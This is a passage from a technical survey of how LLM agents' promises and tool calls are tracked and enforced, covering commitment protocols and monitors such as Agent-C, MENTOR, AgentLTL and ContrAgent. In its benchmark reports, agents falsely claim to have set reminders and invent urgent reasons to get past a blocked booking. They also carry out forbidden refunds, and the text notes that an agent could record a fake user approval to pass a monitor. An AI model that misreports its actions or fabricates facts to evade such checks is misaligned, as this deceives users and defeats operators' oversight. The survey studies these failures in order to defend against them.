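| Release | the creditor | the debtor no longer owes anything |
| Delegate | the debtor | another agent becomes the debtor |
| Assign | the creditor | another agent becomes the creditor |
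| Expire | the antecedent's deadline passes | the debtor never has to act |
| Violate | the consequent's deadline passes after detachment | the debtor has broken the promise |

Accounts differ on who is responsible after a debtor delegates a commitment. In Yolum and Singh's account, the new debtor replaces the old one entirely, while Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, keeps the original debtor ultimately responsible. If a customer-service agent delegates a refund to a payments agent that then fails, only Singh's later version lets the customer hold the customer-service agent responsible.

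In Cupid, the merchant's promise could look like this, with times in days:

```
commitment Purchase merchant to customer
create     quote
detach     payment[, quote + 10]
discharge  shipment[, payment + 5]
```

Suppose the merchant sends the quote on 1 June. The customer must pay before 11 June, and the merchant must ship less than five days after the payment.

| Events after the quote | State of the commitment |
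|---|---|
| Customer pays on 4 June, merchant ships on 7 June | detached on 4 June, discharged on 7 June |
| Merchant ships on 3 June, customer pays on 8 June | discharged |
| Customer pays on 4 June, merchant never ships | detached on 4 June, violated on 9 June |
| Customer never pays | expired on 11 June |

The top two rows contain the same messages in opposite orders, and both satisfy the commitment. In the second row, Cupid reports the discharge only on 8 June because it calculates the shipping deadline from the payment date. Shipping first is also risky for the merchant, because if the payment never arrives, this commitment expires and gives the merchant no claim to the money. To have that claim, the merchant needs a separate commitment in which the customer promises to pay if the goods arrive.

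### Meaning instead of order

Yolum and Singh argued that state machines constrain agents too much because they list the legal sequences of messages without defining what the messages mean. Their example is NetBill, a protocol for selling goods online. The customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then delivers the encrypted goods, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant sends a receipt containing the decryption key.

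A state machine for this sequence would reject several reasonable sales. A merchant may advertise by sending a quote nobody requested, or deliver software as a trial before the customer has accepted. A customer in an emergency may accept without asking the price.

Yolum and Singh therefore defined each message by its effect on commitments. A quote commits the merchant to deliver the goods if the customer promises to pay, and to send the receipt if the customer pays. An acceptance commits the customer to pay if the goods arrive. They wrote these effects in the event calculus, a logic in which events make facts start or stop being true, and used a planner to find possible runs. The planner found two runs that end with the goods delivered and the customer committed to pay. In one, the merchant sends a quote, the customer accepts, and the merchant delivers the goods. The other is the same but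 without the quote.

A run is complete when no unconditional commitment remains open. If one remains open, its debtor has not complied with the protocol. An agent with the necessary software can compute its next step from the open commitments, and a simpler agent can follow a state machine compiled from the same specification.

This freedom can be dangerous where order matters. Under the commitment C(company, customer, approval, refund), a refund paid before approval would discharge the commitment, just as the early shipment did, so an unapproved refund would count as a promise kept. Yolum and Singh can restore the order where necessary by adding preconditions. In their version of NetBill, a receipt has no effect until the customer has paid. A company would need a similar precondition for approval, or a separate check that blocks the payment tool until the refund is approved.

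### Why a gate cannot keep a promise

A gate can block a bad action, but it can't block a broken promise, because the breach is an action that did not happen. A monitor can't detect the breach either if the promise has no deadline, because keeping it is then a liveness property. Chopra and Singh give rules for writing commitments so that, if the debtor does nothing, a detached commitment is always violated within a finite time.

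If the commitment has a deadline, a monitor can detect the violation, but it needs a clock because the merchant's failure to ship produces no message. Cupid translates each state of a commitment into a database query, so a company could list every overdue shipment once an hour. Torroni, Chesani and colleagues (2009) added time to commitments in a version of the event calculus designed for checks both before and during a run.

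Detection is useful only if the system acts on it, for example by sending a reminder shortly before the deadline. For a language model agent, the reminder also has to start the agent, because the model does not run until a program calls it.

After a violation, the system can require compensation. In Singh's example, a merchant who violates the shipping commitment must refund the price within nine days. In the third row above, the refund would be due before 18 June. The refund is also a commitment that the merchant can break. The chain therefore has to end with someone who can act without the debtor's cooperation, such as an escrow service that still holds the money. Sanctions work on companies, which have money and a reputation to lose. The closest equivalent for an agent is that its operator restricts what it may do.

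Yolum and Singh treat a prohibition as a promise not to do something, such as a merchant's promise not to send advertisements. A gate can enforce this kind of commitment, in this case by blocking the advertisements.

### How Tosca keeps both parties informed

A debtor can't be expected to act on a commitment it doesn't know about. In an example from *Tosca*, a customer pays an escrow service instead of the merchant and concludes that the merchant must now ship within five days. The merchant has received no message about the payment, so it believes nothing is due yet.

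Tosca calls the parties aligned if any such difference in knowledge is harmless. The debtor must be able to infer that a commitment is created, detached or violated whenever the creditor can, and the creditor must be able to infer that it is discharged or expired whenever the debtor can. The merchant may therefore know about its own quote before the customer does, but it must learn of the customer's payment.

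Tosca takes an information protocol written in BSPL and a set of commitments written in Cupid, and works out which messages each party would have to see. In the escrow example, it adds a message in which the customer forwards the payment details to the merchant. The paper proves that adding such messages preserves the original protocol's safety and liveness, and that any run can continue to a point where the parties are aligned.

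The proof assumes that message delays and clock differences don't make the parties disagree about deadlines. In practice, deadlines should be at least ten times the largest message delay or clock difference. Tosca also doesn't force anyone to forward a message. If a customer forgets to forward one, the merchant stays uninformed, and the failure is again an action that did not happen.

The BSPL protocol determines which messages a party can send, and the commitments determine which ones it owes. If the designer makes the shipping request depend on the payment number, the merchant can no longer ship before payment, but the promise to ship within five days of payment stays the same.

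A central record makes alignment much easier. *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (Costantini, 2014) describes a design in which an "institutional agent" sees every message and maintains all commitments. A harness that runs all of a company's agents could play this role. Tosca's approach is more useful between companies that don't share a record.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

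A language model agent can make a promise that its configuration already prevents it from keeping. For example, a chatbot may write "I'll remind you tomorrow" although no program will run it again until the user sends another message. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an empty commitment. The agent may also lack the necessary tool, or may promise that a colleague will call when it has no way to contact one.

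Tang and colleagues also counted two related failures. In a false claim, the agent reports "Reminder set" without having set one. In an unanchored promise, the agent promises a reminder but never calls its reminder tool.

In the experiment, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Each model ran in five set-ups: no tools, basic tools such as a calculator, and basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory or a way to file tickets for human staff. Each set-up used two personas, both with and without a description of what the agent could do after its reply, for a total of 23,440 responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the promises and judged the replies, and fixed rules determined whether each promise was feasible.

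With no tools and no description, 45.9% of the general assistant's responses failed. Empty commitments accounted for 37.2 percentage points and false claims for 8.7. The failure rate fell to 14.8% with a scheduler, 23.7% with a ticket tool and 28.8% with a memory. Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its responses, though it was judging its own replies.

Tang and colleagues then tested three remedies on the smaller models:

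| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State what the agent can do after its reply | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Also tell it to call the tool or decline | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and rewrite failures | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Only the last remedy enforces anything. It can stop an agent from making a promise that it can't keep, but it can't make the agent follow through. The rewrite never adds a tool call, so the user gets an honest answer but no reminder, even when a scheduler is available. The remaining failure rates are probably too low, because the same checker selected the replies to rewrite and measured the result.

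The 45.9% failure rate does not measure how often chatbots make empty promises in practice, because just over half of the requests came from templates and none came from real chatbot logs, where Tang and colleagues found almost no suitable requests. Across both personas, the models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of those taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. The checker also flagged some acceptable replies. If none of the disputed cases count as failures, the 45.9% falls to 31.5%.

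### Who may cancel a promise

In a group chat, an agent also has to know who can release it from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a shared workplace assistant. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Someone then tells it to cancel the request, and the agenda later becomes final. Only Alice, a person she has named or someone the operator's policy authorises may release the assistant from its promise. Alice's manager may not do so on rank alone.

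The 1,440 episodes varied who spoke, how clearly, how long the assistant had to remember, and whether its prompt contained a policy on cancellations. Wei and colleagues used 1,080 of them for the results. Without the policy, six models made these errors:

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody cancelled | Acted after the creditor cancelled | Dropped the promise after a message from a peer or bot |
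|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room a few turns later. The stronger models remembered the cancellation but accepted cancellations from almost anyone. When a peer directly told them to cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. The last column is lower because it also includes hints and messages from bots, which GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with Alice.

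The first column partly reflects a flaw in the test. One type of request was to post an announcement whose text was not provided, and some models reasonably asked for the text instead of posting. Llama's high rate in the last column is no higher than when nobody cancelled, so the model was mostly forgetting promises rather than obeying peers.

Adding a paragraph of policy raised the share of fully correct runs from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B. It did not stop the smaller models from forgetting. GPT-6 Luna acted after a valid release in 49% of runs with the paragraph, compared with 21% without it.

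Wei and colleagues also showed the models an accurate record of each promise. A record that named only the creditor made Gemma act on released promises more often (74% instead of 53%), presumably because it still listed the promise as open. Adding the promise's status reduced the rate to 32%. A system that tracks commitments therefore needs to record releases as well as the promises themselves.

In a more realistic test, five models kept their own ledger of promises. With the ledger but without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B acted on released promises in 6% of runs, down from 67%. However, all five models recorded cancellations from someone who had no right to cancel, in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs. Every model did better with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone. GPT-6 Luna improved the most, from 49% to 83% fully correct, and the other four gained 4 to 10 points.

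The policy and the ledger are both text in the model's prompt, so neither prevents an error. A harness could check each action against the same ledger and reject errors such as booking the room after Alice has cancelled. It could also refuse to record a release unless the message came from Alice's account or her delegate's, since the chat system identifies the sender. If the agent wrongly drops a promise, there is no action to reject, so the harness could only remind it that the booking is still due. Wei and colleagues did not test such a harness, and their scripted conversations can't show how often these conflicts arise in real teams.

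### G2CP's graph operations

*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) avoids ambiguous promises by removing free text between agents. The agents diagnose faults in industrial machines and share a knowledge graph, a database that links parts, symptoms, faults and repairs. Instead of writing "find the repair procedure for the bearing", an agent sends an operation that starts at bearing B-4521, follows `addressed_by` links for one step and returns the result.

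In G2CP, each message type creates a commitment. A request commits the receiver to run the operation and return the result or an error. A message that reports a result commits the sender to the claim that the data is in the graph, which the receiver can check by running the operation again. For Yolum and Singh, only the debtor, the agent that takes on the obligation, can create a commitment, so a request alone could not bind its receiver. G2CP's rule is reasonable when one company runs all the agents, but it would be hard to justify between companies.

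The software checks each operation before running it and rejects it if it is malformed or the sender lacks permission. It then logs the message and the result for later checks. The commitments have no deadlines or compensation, although operations time out after 30 seconds. Each agent also has a trust score, which loses a tenth of its value after each failed check and triggers human review below 0.5. An agent that starts at 1 would need seven failures in a row to trigger a review.

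Agents using G2CP answered 90% of 500 synthetic maintenance queries correctly, compared with 74% for agents that exchanged JSON messages and 67% for agents that wrote free text. They used 73% fewer tokens for messages than the free-text agents. They also correctly diagnosed 18 of 21 real cases, while the free-text agents correctly diagnosed 11.

These results don't show what the commitments contributed, because no test was run without them. Some of the gain may come from the prompts rather than the message format, since the G2CP agents' prompts listed the types of link to follow and the free-text agents' prompts did not. Rerunning an operation confirms only that a link is in the graph, so an incorrect link would pass. For a domain without a suitable graph, Ben Khaled and Monticolo estimate that building one takes 200 to 500 hours.

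### Tracking, measuring and enforcing

None of these works makes a debtor keep a promise. They differ in what they do instead:

| Work | Role | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Yolum and Singh | specifies commitments and plans runs | nothing |
| Chopra and Singh | tracks commitments and detects violations | nothing |
| *Tosca* | adds messages that keep both parties informed | nothing |
| Tang and colleagues | measure empty promises | an empty promise, by rewriting the reply |
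| Wei and colleagues | measure wrongful cancellations and tests a ledger | nothing |
| Ben Khaled and Monticolo | define commitments that agents can check | operations that the sender may not perform |

### Finding promises in free text

In Cupid, Tosca and G2CP, commitments arise from structured messages. But language model agents often make promises in ordinary prose, so a monitor would first need another model to find them. *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) points out that these agents have no explicit record of their commitments, and describes reliably translating conversations into formal states as an open problem.

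Tang and colleagues compared their detector's results with human labels. When the detector found a promise in a reply, the annotators agreed 94% of the time, but it found none in 31% of the replies where annotators had marked one. Two annotators agreed closely on how to classify the replies, with a kappa of 0.94, so the concept is fairly clear. A monitor that depended on this detector would miss many promises and never send reminders about them.

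G2CP still needs a model to translate the user's words into entities in the graph. One of its three wrong diagnoses on real cases occurred because the description "intermittent noise" was too vague to match reliably.

These errors are a strong reason not to let extracted promises trigger payments. They matter less if a structured event creates the commitment, such as a supervisor pressing an approval button or an agent filing a ticket, because the monitor can then track the deadline without interpreting prose. Extraction can serve as a second check that looks for promises without a matching tool call. A false alarm there causes an unnecessary rewrite, which is less harmful than missing a promise and leaving a customer waiting for money that no system has recorded as due.

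## Agent-C, AgentLTL and MENTOR: temporal rules over tool calls

Temporal rules let a language model agent choose the order of its tool calls within limits, much as commitments leave the parties free to order their actions. The developer states only the orderings that matter, such as "identify the customer before opening an order", and the monitor allows any sequence of calls that follows them.

Suppose a customer asks about delivery times after the agent has proposed a refund. The refund state machine would block the delivery lookup because its table has no row for it, while a temporal rule about payments and approvals would not restrict it. The risk is that temporal rules also allow harmful calls the developer forgot to restrict. Without a rule about store credit, the agent can give away any amount, whereas a full protocol blocks every call its author did not foresee.

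### Four temporal operators

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Each operator makes a statement about the current event in a trace.

| Operator | It holds at an event if | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| always, `G` | the condition holds now and at every later event | `G(not delete_account)`: the agent never deletes an account |
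| eventually, `F` | the condition holds now or at some later event | `G(open_ticket -> F close_ticket)`: the agent closes every ticket it opens |
| previously, `O` | the condition holds now or held at some earlier event | `G(get_order -> O authenticate)`: authentication precedes access to orders |
| since, `S` | the second condition held at some point and the first has held ever since | `G(pay -> (not change_amount S approve))`: nobody changed the amount between approval and payment |

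"Previously" only checks that an event occurred earlier, so one approval can permit any number of later payments. The trace "approve, pay, pay" satisfies a rule that every payment needs an earlier approval, although the refund state machine would reject the second payment. To limit each approval to one payment, the developer can require an approval before each payment, with no other payment in between.

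An "eventually" rule is a liveness property, so it can fail only when the run ends. Deadlines in hours or days need metric temporal logic, which adds clock times.

### AgentSpec's rules as a baseline

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, uses simpler rules with a trigger, a condition and an action. In outline, a refund rule would be:

```
trigger:    the agent requests pay
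condition:  the history contains no approval for this customer
action:     stop the call
```

An AgentSpec condition can read earlier calls and their results, but the developer has to write the code that searches them for each rule. A temporal operator has a fixed meaning, so software can also work out what a rule still requires or whether two rules conflict.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AgentSpec on the retail tasks of τ-bench with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. AgentSpec raised the share of runs that followed the shop's policy from 38% to 84%. In the airline tasks, it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. These results also depend on how well the researchers wrote the rules for AgentSpec, which was a competitor to their own system, Agent-C.

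### Agent-C's specification language

Agent-C has five predicates. `Forall` and `Exists` restrict single calls, while `Before`, `After` and `Seq` relate pairs of calls. In a retail task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives her order number. The agent must identify her before it opens the order. In simplified notation, the rule is:

```
Before( get_order_details(order),
        f = find_user_id_by_email(any address),
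        where output(f) is a known user
        and output(f) == state(owner of order)
        and state(order exists) )
```

Each call to `get_order_details` must follow an email lookup that returned the order's owner. An agent that had identified another customer could not open Sofia's order. However, the lookup checks only the email address, so anyone who knows Sofia's address would pass.

The expression `output(f)` refers to an earlier result, and `state(...)` reads the company's database through a function that cannot change it. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data between the check and the call. If a second agent edited the order during that time, the check would be out of date.

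State checks also cover facts that never appear in the trace. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The rule for this allows a refund if the database shows that the payment methods match, or if the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". As printed, the rule does not check that the gift card belongs to the customer, so the refund tool would have to check that.

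### Checking a proposed call

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula. Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then determines whether some continuation could satisfy every rule:

1. If the agent requests Sofia's order first, no later event can place an identification before it. The formula has no solution, and Agent-C rejects the call.
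2. If the agent has already identified Sofia, the formula has a solution and the call runs.
3. If the agent opens a ticket that it must close later, the formula also has a solution, because the closing call may still come.
4. If the agent tries to finish with the ticket open, Agent-C adds an event that rules out further calls. The formula now has no solution, and the run ends with an error.

The last case reports the missing step but does not carry it out. Agent-C runs a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so a timeout blocks the call. In the experiments, Z3 had two minutes for each check. Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C returns leaves the trace compliant, meaning that some continuation can still satisfy the rules. The proof applies to the trace as recorded and does not establish that the records are true.

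### Checking during generation

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can control how the model writes a call. A grammar forces the output to be a tool name followed by arguments. The model writes one argument at a time, and if it writes text where a number belongs, Agent-C discards only that argument. Z3 checks the temporal rules once the call is complete. If the check fails, Agent-C backtracks to the tool name and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected choice.

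When a provider hides the token probabilities, Agent-C sends the prompt again and requests a new call instead of backtracking. Both methods enforce the same rules, but backtracking uses fewer tokens. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote 359 tokens per turn with backtracking and 600 with repeated prompts. It also completed more tasks within the rules with backtracking, 42.1% against 36.5%.

The main experiment used all 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with three trials each:

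| Model | Domain | Followed the rules: without Agent-C | With | Completed within the rules: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
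| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100% follows largely from the design, as it did for Concordat. The gains in completion are harder to interpret, because a run that finishes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure. Claude broke a rule in 7% of its unguarded retail runs. If it finished the task in all of those runs, its success rate ignoring rule violations was 83.5%, and Agent-C lowered it to 80.5%.

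In another 17 tasks per domain, the customer tried to obtain something forbidden. In one, the customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and Claude attempted it when running without Agent-C. Claude carried out the forbidden action in 29% of the retail runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task with cooperative customers when using Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with neither. Memory use rose by only 3%.

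### MENTOR's unsafe and progressing calls

Agent-C can reject a call, but its rules do not tell the agent which call to make instead. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, designed their system to supply that advice. Their example is a company manual for booking business trips. Part of it becomes:

```
not (book_train or book_flight) W check_distance
G( distance_under_500_km -> G not book_flight )
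F( train_booked or flight_booked )
```

The operator `W`, "weak until", means the left side holds until the right side occurs, or forever if it never does. The agent must therefore check the distance before booking, must not fly short distances, and must complete a booking. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

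MENTOR turns these formulas into a game on a finite graph. The agent chooses a call, the environment determines its result, and each position stores the requirements that remain. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable. It is progressing if it helps fulfil an outstanding requirement, such as making the booking. At the start, both booking calls are unsafe and the distance check is progressing. If the check returns 700 km, a second distance check would be safe but useless, and a booking would be progressing.

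If the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests calling `check_distance` for Toronto and Chicago. It can also repair arguments. If the agent requests business class without an urgent reason, Z3 searches for permitted values, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. After an allowed call, MENTOR reminds the agent of any duty it has not yet fulfilled.

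MENTOR prevents the agent from ending the run while a duty is open, but only up to a limit, which was 25 calls in the main tests. It therefore does not guarantee that the agent will fulfill the duty to book.

### Advice against token masking

MENTOR can deliver its decisions through a prompt shield or a token shield. The prompt shield returns advice as text after each call and works with any model. The token shield works during generation and needs access to the model's token probabilities. It masks tokens that lead only to unsafe calls by setting their probability to zero. For example, `book_flight` and `book_train` both begin with `book_`, so if only `book_flight` is unsafe, the shield must not mask that shared beginning.

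The token shield also raises the probability of progressing calls. It adds *ηb* to each relevant token's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The experiments used *η* = 0.5. The value of *b* starts at 1 and grows with every step on which the agent ignores the progressing call. Suppose that call has a probability of 0.1 and a harmless alternative has 0.9. The first boost changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the progressing call a 40% chance. If the agent picks the alternative, the weights on the next step are 1.1 and 0.9, and the chance rises to 55%.

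Masking alone does not guarantee compliance, because the token shield treats each argument separately and two permitted values can form a forbidden combination. MENTOR therefore still checks the finished call. Developers must also adapt the shield to each model's tokens and tool format.

The table shows success in single runs on MANTRA, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow procedural manuals. Each figure is the average across four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 E4B.

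| Domain | No shield | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | MENTOR, advice | MENTOR, token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 56% | 65% | 36% | 76% | 69% |
| Treating patients in a fictional clinic | 51% | 48% | 48% | 72% | 70% |
| Retail | 31% | 39% | 26% | 48% | 49% |
| Airline | 45% | 51% | 36% | 65% | 63% |

DynaGuard uses a specialised language model to judge each call. It once blocked 50 calls in a row, including plain lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation for each one.

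Stronger models made better use of written advice. Averaged over the four domains, Gemma passed all five runs on 62% of tasks with advice and 49% with the token shield. Llama, the oldest of the four models, did so on 21% with advice and 42% with the shield. In one clinic task, Llama had to check the inventory before giving a patient food. With written advice, it did not follow the suggestion and repeated the blocked call, so the patient remained untreated. With the token shield, it checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese.

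Smaller proprietary models also improved, but not on every set of tasks. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 39% to 53% on the retail tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 67% on the airline tasks.

Anand and colleagues describe the added latency as negligible, which is fair for advice but less so for the token shield, which led to many more calls. An unshielded Qwen3 airline task takes about 58 seconds, compared with 70 with advice and 204 with the token shield, based on multiplying the average number of calls by the average time per call.

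### The labelling model

MENTOR's rules depend on facts that often appear only in prose. Before the first tool call, a second language model, the labeller, turns the user's task into structured data such as "Toronto, Chicago, business class, not urgent". It also assigns one of a few fixed labels to each free-text tool result. The rules then use these labels without further interpretation.

The choice of labeller can matter more than the shield. Qwen3 passed all three runs of 80% of the clinic tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, and 68% with a fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 7% with five other open-weight labellers. Without a shield, Qwen3 had passed all five runs in 33% of cases. Passing five runs is harder than passing three, so using a poor labeller was much worse than having no enforcement. The choice of labeller made little difference on the retail tasks.

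Using GPT-4.1 as the labeller cost 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task. The fine-tuned model avoids this charge, though the company still has to run it.

### One AgentLTL specification for scoring, gating and training

*AgentLTL* uses one set of rules to score finished runs, check calls before execution and train a model, whereas MENTOR uses its rules only during a run. An AgentLTL score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. If a procedure has an ordering rule with weight 4, a call-count rule with weight 3 and an argument rule with weight 1, a run that breaks only the ordering rule scores 0.5.

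Before a call runs, AgentLTL checks only the rules that, once broken, no later event can satisfy. It checks other rules, such as "the agent eventually cites a source", at the end of the run. Its milder setting, block-and-warn, rejects a forbidden call but executes it if the model immediately sends the identical call again. This setting therefore can't guarantee that a forbidden call won't run, although models rarely repeated a rejected call. The stricter setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

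In the benchmark, agents followed procedures with up to 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools. Each model had 360 runs per setting:

| Model | Compliance score: no gate | Block-and-warn | Stop after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
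| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Block-and-warn raised the average share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points. It also made runs longer, because some models continued when they would otherwise have stopped. Ending the run was often worse for compliance, since a stopped agent cannot recover from its mistake.

Some violations in this test were harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of ungated runs but followed the full prescribed order in only 15%. The benchmark derives its rules from one correct trace per task, so it penalises other orders that lead to the same result. A developer who writes rules this way gives up the main advantage of temporal rules, their ability to leave harmless choices open.

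The rules can also reveal how an agent found its answer. One rule requires every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in an earlier tool result. When Qwen3.5 397B was asked to locate functions in public code, about half of its answers were correct, but none of the correct ones satisfied the rule. The model had probably recalled the code from training. A refusal that contains no names, paths or numbers passes automatically, so the rule is useful only alongside a test of correctness.

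During training, half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from correct answers and a quarter from similarity to the correct trace. After training on 300 short examples, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered 57% of the full benchmark correctly, up from 13%. Its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its average number of calls fell from 51 to 9. On procedures not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 8% to 46%. Training took 317 hours on one small machine. No comparison model was trained on correct answers alone, so the contribution of the temporal rules is unknown.

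### Contracts that separate the agent from its environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the paper's system, ContrAgent, attributes the problem to the environment rather than the agent, though it may still block the call.

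ContrAgent checks rules by rewriting them after each event, much as a monitor rewrites a trace expression. The rule "no refund until approval" stays the same after a lookup, becomes "true" after an approval and becomes "false" if a refund comes first. The amount of computation per check therefore does not depend on the length of the trace. Rewriting can be late to detect that a rule has become impossible to satisfy, whereas MENTOR computes these cases in advance.

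If a rule requires a particular next action, ContrAgent rejects any other call and sends the agent a message naming the required action. If an "eventually" rule is still unmet at the end of the session, ContrAgent sends a reminder and records a failure if the agent still doesn't take the action.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark that MENTOR's developers also used under the name AgentOrca. Each of seven domains had 40 tasks, some permitted by company policy and some forbidden.

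| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the procedure in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%.

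Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the software that ContrAgent grew out of. When the researchers replayed recorded runs, the rules caught 75% of unsafe traces across 23 models, but only 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the rules, but they do not explain why the same rules stopped almost everything in the live test.

### Blocking, advice and task success

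Blocking need not reduce task success. ContrAgent provides the clearest evidence because it counts permitted tasks separately. Their average completion rate fell by only one point, but the rate for tasks with one or two rules fell from 93% to 78%. ContrAgent's messages can also name the required call, so it did not test blocking alone.

AgentSpec's results on MANTRA come closer to such a test. Compared with no shield, success rose in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and domain and fell in 4, with an average gain of 5 points. The largest loss was 10 points, for Gemma in the clinic domain. DynaGuard often made wrong decisions, which lowered success by 9 points on average. Blocking thus seems to do little harm when it is accurate and a lot when it is wrong. MANTRA scores compliance, so even these results do not measure the effect on ordinary task success.

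It is less certain whether advice repairs the losses. When a user asked for a business-class flight that the manual did not allow, AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and 5 runs ended without a booking. MENTOR suggested economy class instead. Its written advice raised success by an average of 20 points over no shield, four times AgentSpec's gain. In all four cases where AgentSpec had lowered success, MENTOR raised it above the unshielded level.

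But MENTOR also has a labelling model and tracks open duties, while the AgentSpec rules in this test used fixed keywords to interpret text. No experiment ran MENTOR with the same rules and labels but without advice. Agents can also ignore advice, as Llama did in the clinic. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after receiving the message.

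### When a model supplies the truth values

A temporal monitor draws correct conclusions from the facts it receives. If one of those facts comes from a language model, the guarantee covers only what the model reported:

| Fact in the rule | Source | What enforcement guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| An identity lookup came first | the harness's log | the order of the calls |
| The order belongs to this customer | the company's database | a match, if the data are correct and current |
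| The customer confirmed the change | the agent's own report | that the agent reported a confirmation |
| The trip is urgent | a labelling model | that the labeller read the request that way |

The third row applies to Agent-C's own experiments. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the user's approval in the trace. The agent can call this tool itself, so if it misread or invented a "yes", it could record a false approval and be allowed to take the action. The 100% compliance therefore does not establish that every customer agreed.

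MENTOR's separate labeller is safer in this respect. Unshielded agents whose business-class request had failed often invented an urgent reason and tried again. A shielded agent did this once, and MENTOR blocked the attempt because the labeller had found no urgent reason in the user's request. A labelling error would remove that protection. If the labeller missed the request to book, the agent would have no open duty to book and could stop without booking anything.

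A model can also write the rules. MENTOR used Claude Opus 5 to translate the manuals into rules. With these rules, Qwen3 passed all three runs on 64% of the company-operations tasks, compared with 34% with rules written by Claude Sonnet. In a small test of Agent-C, rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same results as handwritten ones. A person can review such rules once, before any agent runs, but can't review a labeller's judgements in advance because the labeller makes new ones during every task.

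ContrAgent needs no labeller because it checks tool names, arguments and text patterns with ordinary code. The same input always produces the same verdict, but a pattern can miss a paraphrase. For consent, the confirmation button that Sikaroudi recommended for Concordat avoids both the labeller and missed paraphrases, provided that the agent cannot press it.

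## AgenticRV and the MonPoly replay: what a monitor must see and control

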